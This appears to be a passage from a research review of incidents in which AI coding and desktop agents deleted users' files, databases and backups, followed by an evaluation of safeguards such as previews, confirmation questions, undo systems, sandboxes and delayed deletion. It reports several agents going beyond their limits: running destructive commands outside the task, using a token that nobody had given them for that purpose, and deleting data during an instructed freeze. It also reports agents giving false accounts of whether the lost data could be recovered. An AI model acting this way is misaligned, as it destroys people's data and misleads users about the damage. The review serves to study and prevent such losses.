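The OECD's summary attributes the deletion to misinterpreting a routine task. On Crane's account, the agent understood the task well enough but was wrong about what the volume was. It also went beyond the task by using a token that nobody had given it for this purpose. More knowledge of the volume would have prevented this loss, but it would not have changed the agent's habit of using any permission it can find.

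### Names that meant something else

In all four cases, the agent used a name that referred to something other than what it had assumed, or to nothing at all.

| Agent | What the agent acted on | What was actually there | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | A new folder for the files | Reportedly no such folder | None reported |
| Claude Code | Folders inside a test copy | Links to 48,218 working files | None reported |
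| GPT-5.6 | A temporary home folder | The user's real home folder | Not stated by OpenAI |
| Claude in Cursor | A volume used for staging | The live database, with its backups | Restored, according to Railway |

A command acts on whatever a name refers to when it runs, and the text of the command may not show what that is. A simple check would have exposed each mistake. The agent could have listed the destination folder, looked for junctions in the mirror, printed the value of `HOME`, or queried the hosting service to find which environment the volume belonged to. These checks are all read-only and take seconds.

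Choosing the right check and running it in the right place is difficult. Gemini inspected the wrong folder. Printing `HOME` in one shell does not show its value in the next. Peng and colleagues likewise found in their tests that agents told to inspect the workspace often missed the one fact that mattered.

These four cases are among the few with enough published detail to follow step by step, so they are not a random sample. A mistake about a folder or a variable is also easier to describe clearly than a vague request that went slightly wrong, so mistakes about names may be less common among all losses than they are here.

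Recovery depended mainly on whether a copy existed outside the agent's reach. Crane's backups failed because one request could delete them along with the original, and Git was no help to the developer with the mirror for much the same reason. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to erase a live system belonging to a user named Grigorev, and that Amazon's cloud service helped him restore the data. Hosting companies may be able to recover data that their customers can't, but customers have no reason to count on it.

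### How far expertise protected the users

Only Gupta was clearly a non-expert. The man with the mirror was a software developer, and Crane ran a software company. OpenAI didn't identify the GPT-5.6 users. The Claude user who lost 700 GB was a developer testing protections against deletion at the time.

We should expect a list of incidents to be full of experts even if expertise is quite a good protection, because experts are more likely to give an agent access to a live database and they know where to publish a complaint that other programmers will read. Suppose experts make up 80% of the people who give agents broad access, and their knowledge halves their risk. They would still account for two thirds of the victims (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, against 0.2 for everyone else).

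An expert who saw `rm -rf "$HOME"` in an approval prompt would probably refuse it, whereas a non-expert might mistake it for ordinary cleanup. An expert would probably also question a request to delete a volume during a routine task. But in the GPT-5.6 cases, users had usually turned off the protections that might have stopped the agent, and expertise could not help users who never saw the command.

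Expertise would have helped less with the mirror. A command to clear out an old test copy looks reasonable. To see the danger, a reviewer would have had to know that the copy contained junctions and that the script would follow them. The developer may well have known about the junctions, but he would have had to think of them at the right moment. Crane knew his own company, but he didn't know what his token could do. In both cases, the user needed to know a particular fact about one machine or account, which general skill with commands doesn't provide.

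Experts have a clearer advantage before and after the accident. They are more likely to know to keep a backup where the agent can't delete it, although two of these users had not done so. Fortune quotes Grigorev as hoping that others will learn from his mistakes and add safeguards to the way they work.

Afterwards, an expert can also question the agent's account of the damage. Gupta had no easy way to tell whether his files were gone, and Gemini said the loss was irreversible although it could not search most of the disk. Someone with more experience might have searched the whole computer for one of the missing file names before believing it. In the same month, according to Vanlightly, an agent from the company Replit told a user that his deleted database could not be recovered, but he tried the rollback anyway and got it back.

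## Incidents in which the user was wrong about the machine

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's agent, which wrote and ran code based on his descriptions of what he wanted. The agent deleted the live database although he had told it to change nothing. It then gave him false information about recovering the data, but he tried the rollback anyway.

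Lemkin had expected that an order would stop the agent. Other users have assumed that an agent could reach only the file they mentioned, that deleted files go to the bin, or that they had a backup. People rarely record such beliefs before they turn out to be wrong, so the evidence for them is mostly what people asked for and where they later looked for the lost files.

### "An instruction is a lock"

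Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". A code freeze is a period when nobody may change the live system, and a company can enforce it by withdrawing people's permission to make changes. Lemkin's freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company was working on a mode for planning with the agent "without risking your codebase", which suggests users had no such mode at the time.

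Instructing a language model not to use a command makes it less likely to write that command, while withdrawing the permission makes the database reject it. Suppose an agent obeys "don't delete anything" 999 times out of 1,000 when a deletion would help it finish a task. Over 1,000 such occasions, there is about a 63% chance that it deletes something. The user would probably have seen it obey hundreds of times by then, and might well have come to believe that the instruction made deletion impossible.

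Instructions can also fail when an agent tries to follow them. Claude Code, for example, mistook linked working files for part of a test copy. Lemkin's freeze was simpler to follow because it ruled out all changes.

The user may also have been wrong to believe that his development work was separate from live data. Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this should never be possible. Someone experimenting with an unfinished application could easily assume that live data is safe. Masad said that Replit had introduced automatic separation of development and production databases and had improved its rollback system. Unlike the planning mode, which helps only users who know when to turn it on, the separation also protects users who don't know what a production database is.

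### When the damage report is wrong too

Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work in his case, but he recovered the data himself. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

A user who can't inspect a database has to judge the damage from the agent's messages. If the agent says it has permanently deleted some records, the user can easily confirm that they are missing from the application, but will find it much harder to check whether they are gone for good, since an empty table looks the same whether or not an older copy exists. An apology makes the claim of permanent loss more convincing, because people don't usually exaggerate their own mistakes. The user may then start rebuilding the data instead of looking for a copy.

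Delay can make a recoverable loss permanent, because services don't keep old copies forever. Customers also keep adding records to a live database after the deletion, and a simple rollback would discard them. After an hour, that might mean losing a few bookings, but after a week the user might have to choose between the old records and the new ones.

A rollback is usually worth trying even if the agent is nearly always right. Suppose the attempt takes ten minutes and the data would take 200 hours to rebuild. Trying saves time on average if there is more than a 1 in 1,200 chance that the agent is wrong. This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, so the user should first copy whatever is left.

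Lemkin later told Nolan that he would no longer rely on such a report and would have challenged it. However, asking the same agent "Are you sure?" may only produce another guess from the same text. The hosting company's support staff or its list of stored copies would be a better source.

### "It can only touch what I mentioned"

On 4 November 2026, William Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes, then went to lunch. When he returned, he found a message from Claude about deleted files. *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, lists the deleted files as the final syllabus for his autumn 2026 course and his lecture notes from 2023. Baude announced the loss on X the next day, in one sentence with a screenshot of Claude's message.

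PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), a Polish news item, translates part of that message. Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted the syllabus and all the "top-level" notes from 2023. It had found one wrong citation but had not edited the notes, so Baude's small job was also unfinished. "Top-level" normally describes files directly in a folder, not in its subfolders. A command such as `rm *` would delete exactly those files, but it is a guess that Claude ran one. The guess is based on a translation of the agent's own account, not on a log.

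It is also unclear what access Baude thought he had given. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that the version of Claude and the interface he used have not been made public. The cause could have been a misread instruction, a fault in Claude's file tools or permissions broader than he intended. Al Watan reports that he wanted to warn people about letting AI tools handle important files, a view he may have reached only afterwards. But Claude was able to delete the syllabus, which was not part of the request, so Claude's access was wider than the task. Baude probably did not expect this, since he went to lunch without making a copy.

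An agent's access usually depends on which folder or account the user has connected. Naming one file in a request tells the agent what to work on, but doesn't make the other files read-only. It is natural for users to assume otherwise, because a word processor with one document open normally changes only that document, and a human research assistant given a list of page numbers to correct wouldn't throw out other files.

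The gap between the task and the agent's access can be much larger. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* mentions a programmer who complained that one of Google's agents had wiped his whole hard drive when it was supposed to delete a cache, a store of temporary files that a computer can normally recreate. Unlike Baude, he had asked for a deletion.

Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, as Claude had suggested. In PC Format's translation, however, Claude also said that the files could not be restored. Al Watan reports only that Claude had not restored them, which fits better with the suggestion to try Dropbox. A translator may have confused "I couldn't restore them" with "they can't be restored", which rules out recovery by any means. A user in a panic could easily make the same mistake and give up too early.

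### "Deleted means in the bin"

Early in 2026 Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to Landymore, its script ran `rm -rf` on a folder that should have been separate and empty but was her existing photo folder. The folder held 15 years of pictures from her camera, including those of their children, friends' weddings and travel.

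Davidov checked the bin, as most people would. Files deleted on a desktop normally go there first, so computer users learn to expect that they can recover them. But `rm` bypasses the bin, and a user who asks an agent to organise a desktop gets no hint that it might use that command. The photos weren't visible in iCloud either, probably because Apple's service stores files and syncs them across devices, so it had copied the deletion too.

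The photos were still recoverable, although they appeared to be lost. Davidov phoned Apple's support line and learned that iCloud could restore an earlier backup. He had been too optimistic about the machine before the deletion and was too pessimistic afterwards. Lemkin could also have wrongly assumed that his data was lost if he had believed what the agent said about the rollback. People who don't know how deletion works may also not know how many copies their computer and its services keep.

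Davidov typed the request, but the photos belonged to his wife. If the agent had asked for approval, the question would have gone to him, and he may have known less than she did about what was in the folder. On a shared computer, the person with the most to lose may not know that an agent is running.

A user can make a similar mistake without any agent. Landymore also mentions a scientist who wrote in *Nature* that he had lost two years of academic work when he changed a ChatGPT setting that made his chat logs disappear. He apparently thought of the conversations as stored work and didn't expect a setting to remove them.

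### "There is a backup"

Alexey Grigorev, the engineer whose live system Claude Code erased, had backups in the form of snapshots, which are copies of the database at particular moments, but the same operation deleted them too. The database held two and a half years of records. Tom's Hardware reports that he had to contact Amazon's business support, which helped him restore the data within about a day.

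People use "backup" for arrangements that protect against different things. An agent with the user's permissions may be able to destroy a copy that would survive a broken laptop.

| Where the copy is | What happens to it when an agent deletes the original |
|---|---|
| In the same folder | It disappears too if the command covers the whole folder |
| In a synchronised folder | The deletion spreads to it, but the service may keep the deleted file for a limited time |
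| In snapshots on the same cloud account | They survive only if neither the command nor the agent's permissions extend to them |
| On an external drive that stays plugged in | It survives unless a command reaches that drive |
| On an external drive in a drawer | It survives, but lacks any changes since someone last connected the drive |

A backup drive kept unplugged gives the best protection but is also the easiest to neglect. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, PocketOS had a complete backup, which Tom's Hardware reports was three months old. Before the hosting company recovered the data, restoring that backup would have left a three-month gap.

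Grigorev now plans to test regularly whether he can restore his database, and to protect it against deletion. He admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" to run commands for Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers, and intends to carry out destructive steps himself. These are sensible precautions for an engineer. Baude and Davidov have probably never heard of a restore test, but one would be useful to them too, and it could be as simple as deleting an unimportant file and trying to get it back.

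A backup also has to last until the user notices the loss. Suppose an agent deletes some old lecture notes without reporting it, the service keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the owner is equally likely to next open the notes on any day of the coming year. The owner then has only about an 8% chance of discovering the loss in time. Baude and Davidov knew about their losses at once because Claude had told them. An unreported deletion in a folder that someone opens once a year would be more dangerous than the alarming mistakes that make the news.

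### Whether users are to blame

Many Reddit users blamed the developer with the 614 links. According to InternetUA, his post got more than 1,400 replies in five days, and a bot that summarised them called the verdict unanimous. Coverage of Grigorev was milder, but Tom's Hardware still wrote that most system administrators would spot basic problems in his approach.

The argument for blaming the user has some merit. The user decides whether to run the agent and is often the only person who knows which files are irreplaceable. Copying a folder before letting an agent tidy it takes a minute or two. Critics' comparison of an agent to a hammer, which can't take the blame for what its owner hits, is weaker. Unlike a hammer's owner, an agent's user may not be able to see what it is about to change. An agent can also produce a written report that the damage is permanent.

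*When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, a pseudonymous post by claudenews (2026), takes a middle position. It accepts that the developer should have had remote version control and that the criticism on Reddit was "not entirely wrong", but argues that many developers wouldn't think about Windows junctions until one had caused them trouble. It concludes that a product needs stronger defaults and shouldn't rely on users having already set up their own safeguards. This is an opinion from an obscure source, but the argument holds up, because a company can't reasonably expect its other customers to prepare for a danger that surprises many professionals.

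The advice to keep backups is harder to follow than it sounds. A user has to know that an agent can destroy files outside the task, or they will back up only the file they want changed. They also have to know that synchronisation copies deletions, that the agent may be able to reach the backup, and how to restore a file. Users who hold the false beliefs described above are therefore less likely to have a backup that works.

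More detailed advice assumes even more of the user. KOCPC, a technology site, recommends running the agent in a container or virtual machine, so that it can reach only the project folder. It also suggests editing a configuration file so that the agent's software rejects commands such as `rm`. Someone who asked an agent to organise a desktop because they find computers tedious is unlikely to do either. Blocking `rm` also doesn't prevent all data loss, because `find` can delete files and `mv` can overwrite them.

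KOCPC's simplest suggestion is a rule that the agent must move unwanted files to a special folder and never delete them. Norman's altered `rm` did much the same thing in 1981, but he changed the command itself. A rule typed into a conversation is another instruction, and the user may wrongly believe that it makes deletion impossible.

Keeping backups is still the best advice. Baude, Lemkin, Davidov and Grigorev all recovered their data from copies that a company held. Davidov didn't know that his existed, so his own prudence hardly explains the recovery. It makes sense to blame an engineer for leaving a live database and its snapshots open to the same deletion, but much less to blame someone for trusting the bin when they had learned to do so from using the rest of the computer. Davidov concluded that people should keep Claude Cowork away from anything "hard to repair", which is good advice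 only for people who can tell in advance what that includes.

### Who gets into the record

These stories reached the press partly because of who told them. Baude is a law professor at a famous university, and Lemkin runs a community of software companies and was posting about his experiment during it. The losses were also newsworthy because they included a professor's notes, a family's photos and a company's database. News reports are unlikely to cover an agent that overwrites a spreadsheet belonging to someone with few followers, even if this happens far more often.

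HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* gives an idea of what is missing from the record. The article is about PocketOS, but it also repeats other examples from the founder's post. In one, a user watched an agent delete a dissertation, applications and parts of the operating system. For a student, that could be worse than a 30-hour outage is for a company, yet the article covers it in part of a sentence and doesn't name the user.

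Prominence may also affect the outcome, since people with an audience or a business account may get help that others don't. Masad responded publicly to Lemkin, and Amazon's support staff worked on Grigorev's database. A student who reports a missing dissertation may get an automated reply, so the four recoveries here are weak evidence of how likely an ordinary user is to recover lost data.

The record includes even fewer non-experts than the headlines suggest. Landymore calls Davidov a developer, Nolan describes Lemkin as a software engineer and tech entrepreneur, and Grigorev is an engineer. Baude is the clearest non-expert, but his published account doesn't include what he thought Claude could access. Reporters usually ask what the agent did and whether the files were recovered. They would learn more about users' false beliefs if they also asked what the user had expected to happen.

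## Trials of designs that keep the pictures aligned

Nick Davidov's agent ran a delete command on a folder that should have been empty but held his family's photos. Asking him first or listing the folder's contents might have exposed the mistake in time. An undo function would have helped even if nobody had noticed the mistake beforehand. Researchers have tested a few such designs with people and more on machines alone. Some are still only proposals.

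### Restating the request

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, tested a design called grounded abstraction matching. The user types a request about a spreadsheet, and a language model turns it into code. The system runs the code without ever showing it to the user, then translates it back into short plain-language steps that the user can edit and resubmit.

In one task, people had to count how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl. The language model sometimes counted the Super Bowls played in New Orleans instead. The restated steps were to select the rows where the host city was New Orleans, select the winner column, and count. One participant saw "Host City" and knew immediately why the answer was wrong, which they could not have learned from the number alone.

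A restatement of the `find` command for /logs might be "look in /logs and every folder inside it, select files whose names end in .log, including hidden ones, and delete them permanently". Someone who wanted to clear only the top folder could correct the first step.

Half of the 24 participants used the restating system, and the other half used one that gave general advice, such as to break a task into steps. Everyone completed all three tasks. The people who saw restatements took 33 minutes on average, against 28 for the others, and needed more attempts on every task, though the differences were not statistically reliable. The restatement group was better at recognising a partly correct answer and building on it, moving on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group.

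This is modest evidence for the design. Only three participants had little or no programming experience, and the system prevented anyone from overwriting the original data, so nobody could lose any. Participants said that the restatements increased their trust, but that trust is useful only if the restatement is right and the user reads it properly.

A fixed algorithm analysed the code and translated it into steps, which is safer than having a language model describe its own work. When Liu and colleagues had the language model turn the unedited steps back into code, the new code gave the same result only about 85% of the time. For a deletion, the system should therefore run the code it has just restated, and restate any new version before running it.

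People can also read an accurate description and miss the problem. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of data analyses, warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who found the most. The participants still missed serious flaws, including some that none of them found. In one task, five of the ten noticed that the AI had tested only $1,000 when it was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200.

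In a second survey, Virk and Liu split the accounts into clearly separated steps, and eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw. When they added alternative methods to each step, only four of nine did. The clearer layout made little difference to how often people noticed most other flaws. People were also better at spotting a wrong statement than an omission, so they could easily miss that a restatement leaves out the hidden files.

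In the *NaturalEdit* (2025) user study, programmers' median rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 6.5 when they could edit a plain-language view of the code. But people can feel that they understand code without being able to find its faults. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that directs readers to the lines most likely to differ from the request. With this help and some automatic checking, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the test. Pointing non-experts to a few doubtful lines seems more realistic than expecting them to study every line.

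A restatement describes the rule in the code, but not what it will match on a particular machine. "Delete everything in the test copy" would have been an accurate restatement for the developer with the 614 links, and he would probably have approved it.

### Asking before acting

By asking the user, an agent can learn things that are in neither the code nor the folder, such as whether anyone still needs last month's logs. The recent evidence on when agents ask comes from tests with simulated users or no users.

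In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project, and worded each in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague. They tested five combinations of agent and language model on these jobs. The agent asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination.

When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the target was as vague as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%. Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but they acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when the damage would stay contained (65.5%).

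Ji and colleagues think this is because a missing target suggests an obvious question ("Which branch?"), while danger doesn't. The language models were small or are now dated, so current agents may do better. The surrounding software also mattered, as one language model produced a question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% inside another agent, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex's dedicated tool for asking questions made asking easier, but they didn't test this separately.

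*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten newer language models, partly with pairs of scenarios that differed in one detail. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent is about to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, in one version, and to delete it permanently in the other. When the language models only had to judge a proposed action, all ten chose to go ahead less often if it was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points.

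Every model asked the user less often when doing the work itself than it had recommended asking in the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite recommended asking 47.5% of the time but asked only 4.2% of the time. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but an agent may evidently delete a file where it would have advised another agent to ask.

The language models also made the opposite mistake of acting when they should have held back. Pochampally compared their judgements with the majority view of three computer science students. GPT-5.6 Sol would have acted in 55% of the cases where the students would not, and held back in 19% of the cases where the students would have acted. Three students is a small sample, and they often disagreed with each other. When a written rule determined the answer, however, the three language models tested followed it almost perfectly.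 A rule such as "ask before permanently deleting anything the user didn't name" should therefore help, although these tests were short and an agent may stop following a rule in a long session.

Many of the questions agents ask waste the user's time. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) sorted 609 questions that agents asked simulated users. Only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with the requirements. Some of the 53% may have been reasonable requests for confirmation, but users can become habituated to frequent questions, just as they can to approval prompts. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) also mentions this risk and proposes that agents sort actions into ones to carry out, ask about or refuse.

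*CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change what the code does. In coding tests with four language models, it balanced missed and needless questions better than three other methods. By this standard, an agent should ask about compressed logs only if the folder contains some, so it has to check the folder first. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that a typical user must be able to answer them. A non-expert can say whether they need a record of last month's errors, but probably not whether a pattern should match a leading dot.

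Even a sensible answer to a confirmation prompt can cause trouble later. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a to-do file and, when the agent asks for confirmation, replies "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent then saves a note that the user prefers "decisive action without confirmation prompts". The user was talking about one small file, but the note could influence every later job.

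### Showing the effect first

A preview shows what a command would change before it runs. It can correct a mistake about the machine that the user and the language model share, because its information comes from the machine. Here is a possible preview of `find /logs -type f -name '*.log' -delete` for the 50-file folder described at the start. The subfolder's name, `web`, is invented.

| | Raw command | Preview |
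|---|---|---|
| Files to delete | Names ending in `.log` | 45 files |
| Folders touched | `/logs`, with no mention of subfolders | 15 files in `/logs` and 30 in `/logs/web` |
| Hidden files | No mention | 3 of the 45, including `.system.log` |
| Files left in place | No mention | 5 compressed logs |
| Recovery | No mention | Not from the bin; no backup found |

Software can fill in most of this by running the same search with `-print` instead of `-delete`, which lists the matching files without deleting them. The numbers should come from that list, not from the language model's estimate. The last row is harder to get right. "No backup found" doesn't prove that there is none, and the agent may also be able to delete a backup that the software finds.

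A preview is wrong if it doesn't follow the same rules as the command. The script that deleted 48,218 working files followed the links in the test copy. A preview that skipped those links would have listed only the roughly 7,300 files that were meant to be deleted. The safest way to preview a command is therefore to run the command itself on a disposable copy and list what changed.

The folder may also change while the user is reading the list. If a program writes ten more logs, the command will delete 55 files instead of the 45 listed. The software could avoid this by deleting only the listed files. Wang describes a similar safeguard for stored records, in which the service accepts a change only if the record is still the version the agent last saw.

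The evidence that previews help people is indirect. Virk and Liu's survey suggests that a clear layout helps with obvious problems, and a count of 48,000 files would look wrong to almost anyone who expected a few thousand. Users might still miss a subtler error, such as the timesheet deletion in Yan's experiment, which some people approved despite a plain-language prompt. A preview also can't show whether the three hidden files matter.

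### Undoing a command later

Gyawali and colleagues designed NaSh, short for natural language shell, assuming that some mistakes will get through. They describe using a shell as a cycle of four steps: develop a command, run it, inspect the result and, if it is wrong, revert to the earlier state and try again. Language models help mainly with the first step, so NaSh adds support for inspecting and reverting.

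In NaSh, the language model writes a script instead of acting on the machine directly. The user can rerun the script and get the same commands, even if the language model would write something different the next time. The script runs in a sandbox that records changes to files. NaSh then produces a summary of every file or folder the script added, deleted or altered, which the user can inspect before keeping or reverting the changes.

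For scripts that people want to reuse, NaSh would also look for conditions that change what the script does, such as a missing file, and create throwaway folders to test them. A user might then discover that a script works today but would delete the wrong thing next month.

The proposal depends on how the sandbox stores changes. An ordinary overlay leaves the real files untouched and puts the new versions in a separate layer. The system deletes the layer if the user rejects the changes, or copies the new versions over the real files if the user accepts them. This works well for previews, but other programs can't see the changes until the user accepts them, and after that the user can no longer undo them. If several commands are waiting for acceptance, the computer also has to search through all their layers to find the current version of a file.

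An inverse overlay instead changes the real files immediately and saves the old versions in the layer. Every program works with the current files, and the user can still undo a change long afterwards. The layers don't slow down normal use, because the computer needs them only for an undo.

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to raise the price of tea on a price list and, the next day, the price of cake. A week later, the owner decides the tea change was a mistake and undoes only that command.

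| Event | Real file | Old versions saved |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | Tea 2, cake 4 | None |
| First command raises tea to 3 | Tea 3, cake 4 | First layer: tea 2, cake 4 |
| Second command raises cake to 5 | Tea 3, cake 5 | First layer: tea 2, cake 4; second layer: tea 3, cake 4 |
| Owner undoes the first command | Tea 2, cake 4 | Second layer: tea 3, cake 4 |

The owner wanted the price of tea to be 2 and the price of cake to be 5. But the first layer holds the whole file as it was before either change, so restoring it also removes the new cake price. If the owner then undid the second command too, the unwanted tea price would come back. The problem would not have occurred if the two commands had changed different files.

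Gyawali and colleagues propose numbering each version of a file, so that the system would detect that something had changed the price list since the first command and ask the user before restoring it. A café owner could probably resolve a conflict between two prices, but not one between programs. If one command installs a program and a later command installs a second program that needs it, undoing only the first command breaks the second program, even if the two commands changed none of the same files. To detect this, the system would need to track which files each program reads and also get hints from the programs.

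Saved versions also take up space. If someone deletes 45 logs because the disk is full, an inverse overlay keeps all 45, and the disk stays full until the user gives up the option to undo the deletion. NaSh could discard the oldest layers automatically when space runs low, but the user might need one of them to reverse a mistake they have just discovered.

NaSh can't undo changes on other computers this way. If a script deletes a cloud database, the old version was never on the user's disk, so the inverse overlay has nothing to save. If it sends private data to a stranger, the stranger still has the data after the user's files are restored. NaSh would therefore block network access unless the user allowed it. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that services could let programs request an undo within a stated time limit, though some services might reverse an action without refunding the payment.

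The paper proposes a design and reports no user study, so it is unknown whether non-experts would understand the summaries or choose the right command to undo.

Others have built undo functions for agents. The programming agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) logs changes made with its own file tools but misses the side effects of shell commands, so the agent also takes a snapshot of the project at each step. The snapshots leave out files that the project's version control ignores. This is sensible for files a computer can recreate, but risky if someone's only copy of a dataset is on the ignore list.

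In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves the files in an agent's workspace together with the text in its context window. The system restores both, because an agent that kept the later text might continue as if its undone changes were still there. They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks with two language models and no human users. Agents that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that carried on, started again, or had a safety checker review each action. This shows that rewinding helps agents finish work, but not that it recovers users' data. The agent also chooses when to rewind, and it has no reason to do so if it has mistaken a failure for a success.

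Undo is still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found some way to reverse a change in only 27 of 435 works, and a way to reverse effects outside the system in even fewer.

### Limiting what a mistake can reach

A sandbox can stop a command from touching anything outside a chosen folder, whatever the user and the language model believe. But it doesn't protect files inside that folder, which are often the ones the user cares about. Claude, for example, needed access to Baude's notes to correct the page numbers.

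Separate credentials do the same job for online services. If the agent has a token that works only in the test environment, the service will refuse its request to delete the live database. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, already offered tokens limited to one project or environment when the database was deleted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway planned to revisit this.

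Railway's most concrete change was to delay volume deletions requested through its API. These had taken effect immediately, while customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), the 48-hour delay now applies to both. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups, which had appeared to be gone after the PocketOS incident. It keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, separate from any backups customers set up.

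Abdelwahab's earlier article, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains the delay. When someone deletes a volume on the website, the system records a deletion date, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours. If anyone cancels in that time, it restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data. If the process runs into an error, the system clears the deletion date instead of deleting the volume.

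A delay like this requires no understanding of commands, but customers can misjudge which deletions it covers. In *Postgres volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, about two weeks before the change. An employee replied that the documented 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website, so it did not cover this one.

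In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, another customer, posting as egartei5, described accidentally deleting a database service, then recreating it and reconnecting the old volume. The website was working again, but the volume was still scheduled for deletion on 12 August. The customer had noticed, and Railway's support bot pointed to a restoration link in an email. Someone who assumed the problem was over because the website worked could have lost the data on that date.

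The delay also does not help with deletions inside a volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad had used a database command that removes a whole group of tables. The volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to cancel. The customer had no backup of their own and asked Railway to check its disaster copies.

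Even when a delay works as intended, 48 hours is short. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the data is gone by six on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. A backup under a separate account, which the agent's credentials can't alter, lasts longer and also covers deletions inside a database, but someone has to set it up.

These limits are in everyday use, and their mechanisms are simple enough to test on a machine. The support threads show some of the ways the limits fail, but not how often customers recover their data in time.

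### What each design asks of the user

Some designs reduce the chance of lasting loss by making wrong commands less likely, others by making it more likely that a wrong command is stopped or that the data can be recovered.

| Design | Mainly reduces the chance that | What a non-expert has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the request | Nothing stops a wrong command | Read the steps and notice what is wrong or missing | Tested on people, but not with deletions |
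| Asking before acting | A wrong command arises | Answer correctly, and keep paying attention | Recent tests on machines only |
| Preview | Nothing stops a wrong command | Recognise an unexpected number or file | Indirect evidence from people |
| Undo of file changes | Data can't be recovered | Notice in time and choose what to undo | NaSh only proposed; related systems tested on machines |
| Sandbox or separate credentials | Nothing stops a wrong command | Nothing, if the supplier sets sensible limits | In use |
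| Delayed deletion | Data can't be recovered | Notice and cancel before the deadline | In use |
| Backup the agent can't reach | Data can't be recovered | Nothing in advance if the supplier runs it, then ask for a restore | In use |

Designs that act before a deletion mostly need the user to judge correctly, at that moment, whether to delete files they may not have looked at for years. Designs that act afterwards only need the user to notice the loss, which is easier when a whole folder is missing than when a few old notes are. For a non-expert, the least demanding choice is probably a supplier that limits what the agent can access and keeps deleted data by default. Questions and previews are still useful, because a backup can't take back a sent email or restore work done since the last copy.

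Combining designs could help a great deal. In the earlier invented example, an agent caused 1.8 permanent losses per 10,000 requests. If better questions halved the number of wrong commands, and delayed deletion prevented three quarters of the remaining permanent losses, the rate would fall to about 0.23. This assumes that the two work independently. However, people who know they can undo a deletion may read the next preview less carefully, and the mistakes that questions fail to catch may be subtle ones that nobody notices within 48 hours.
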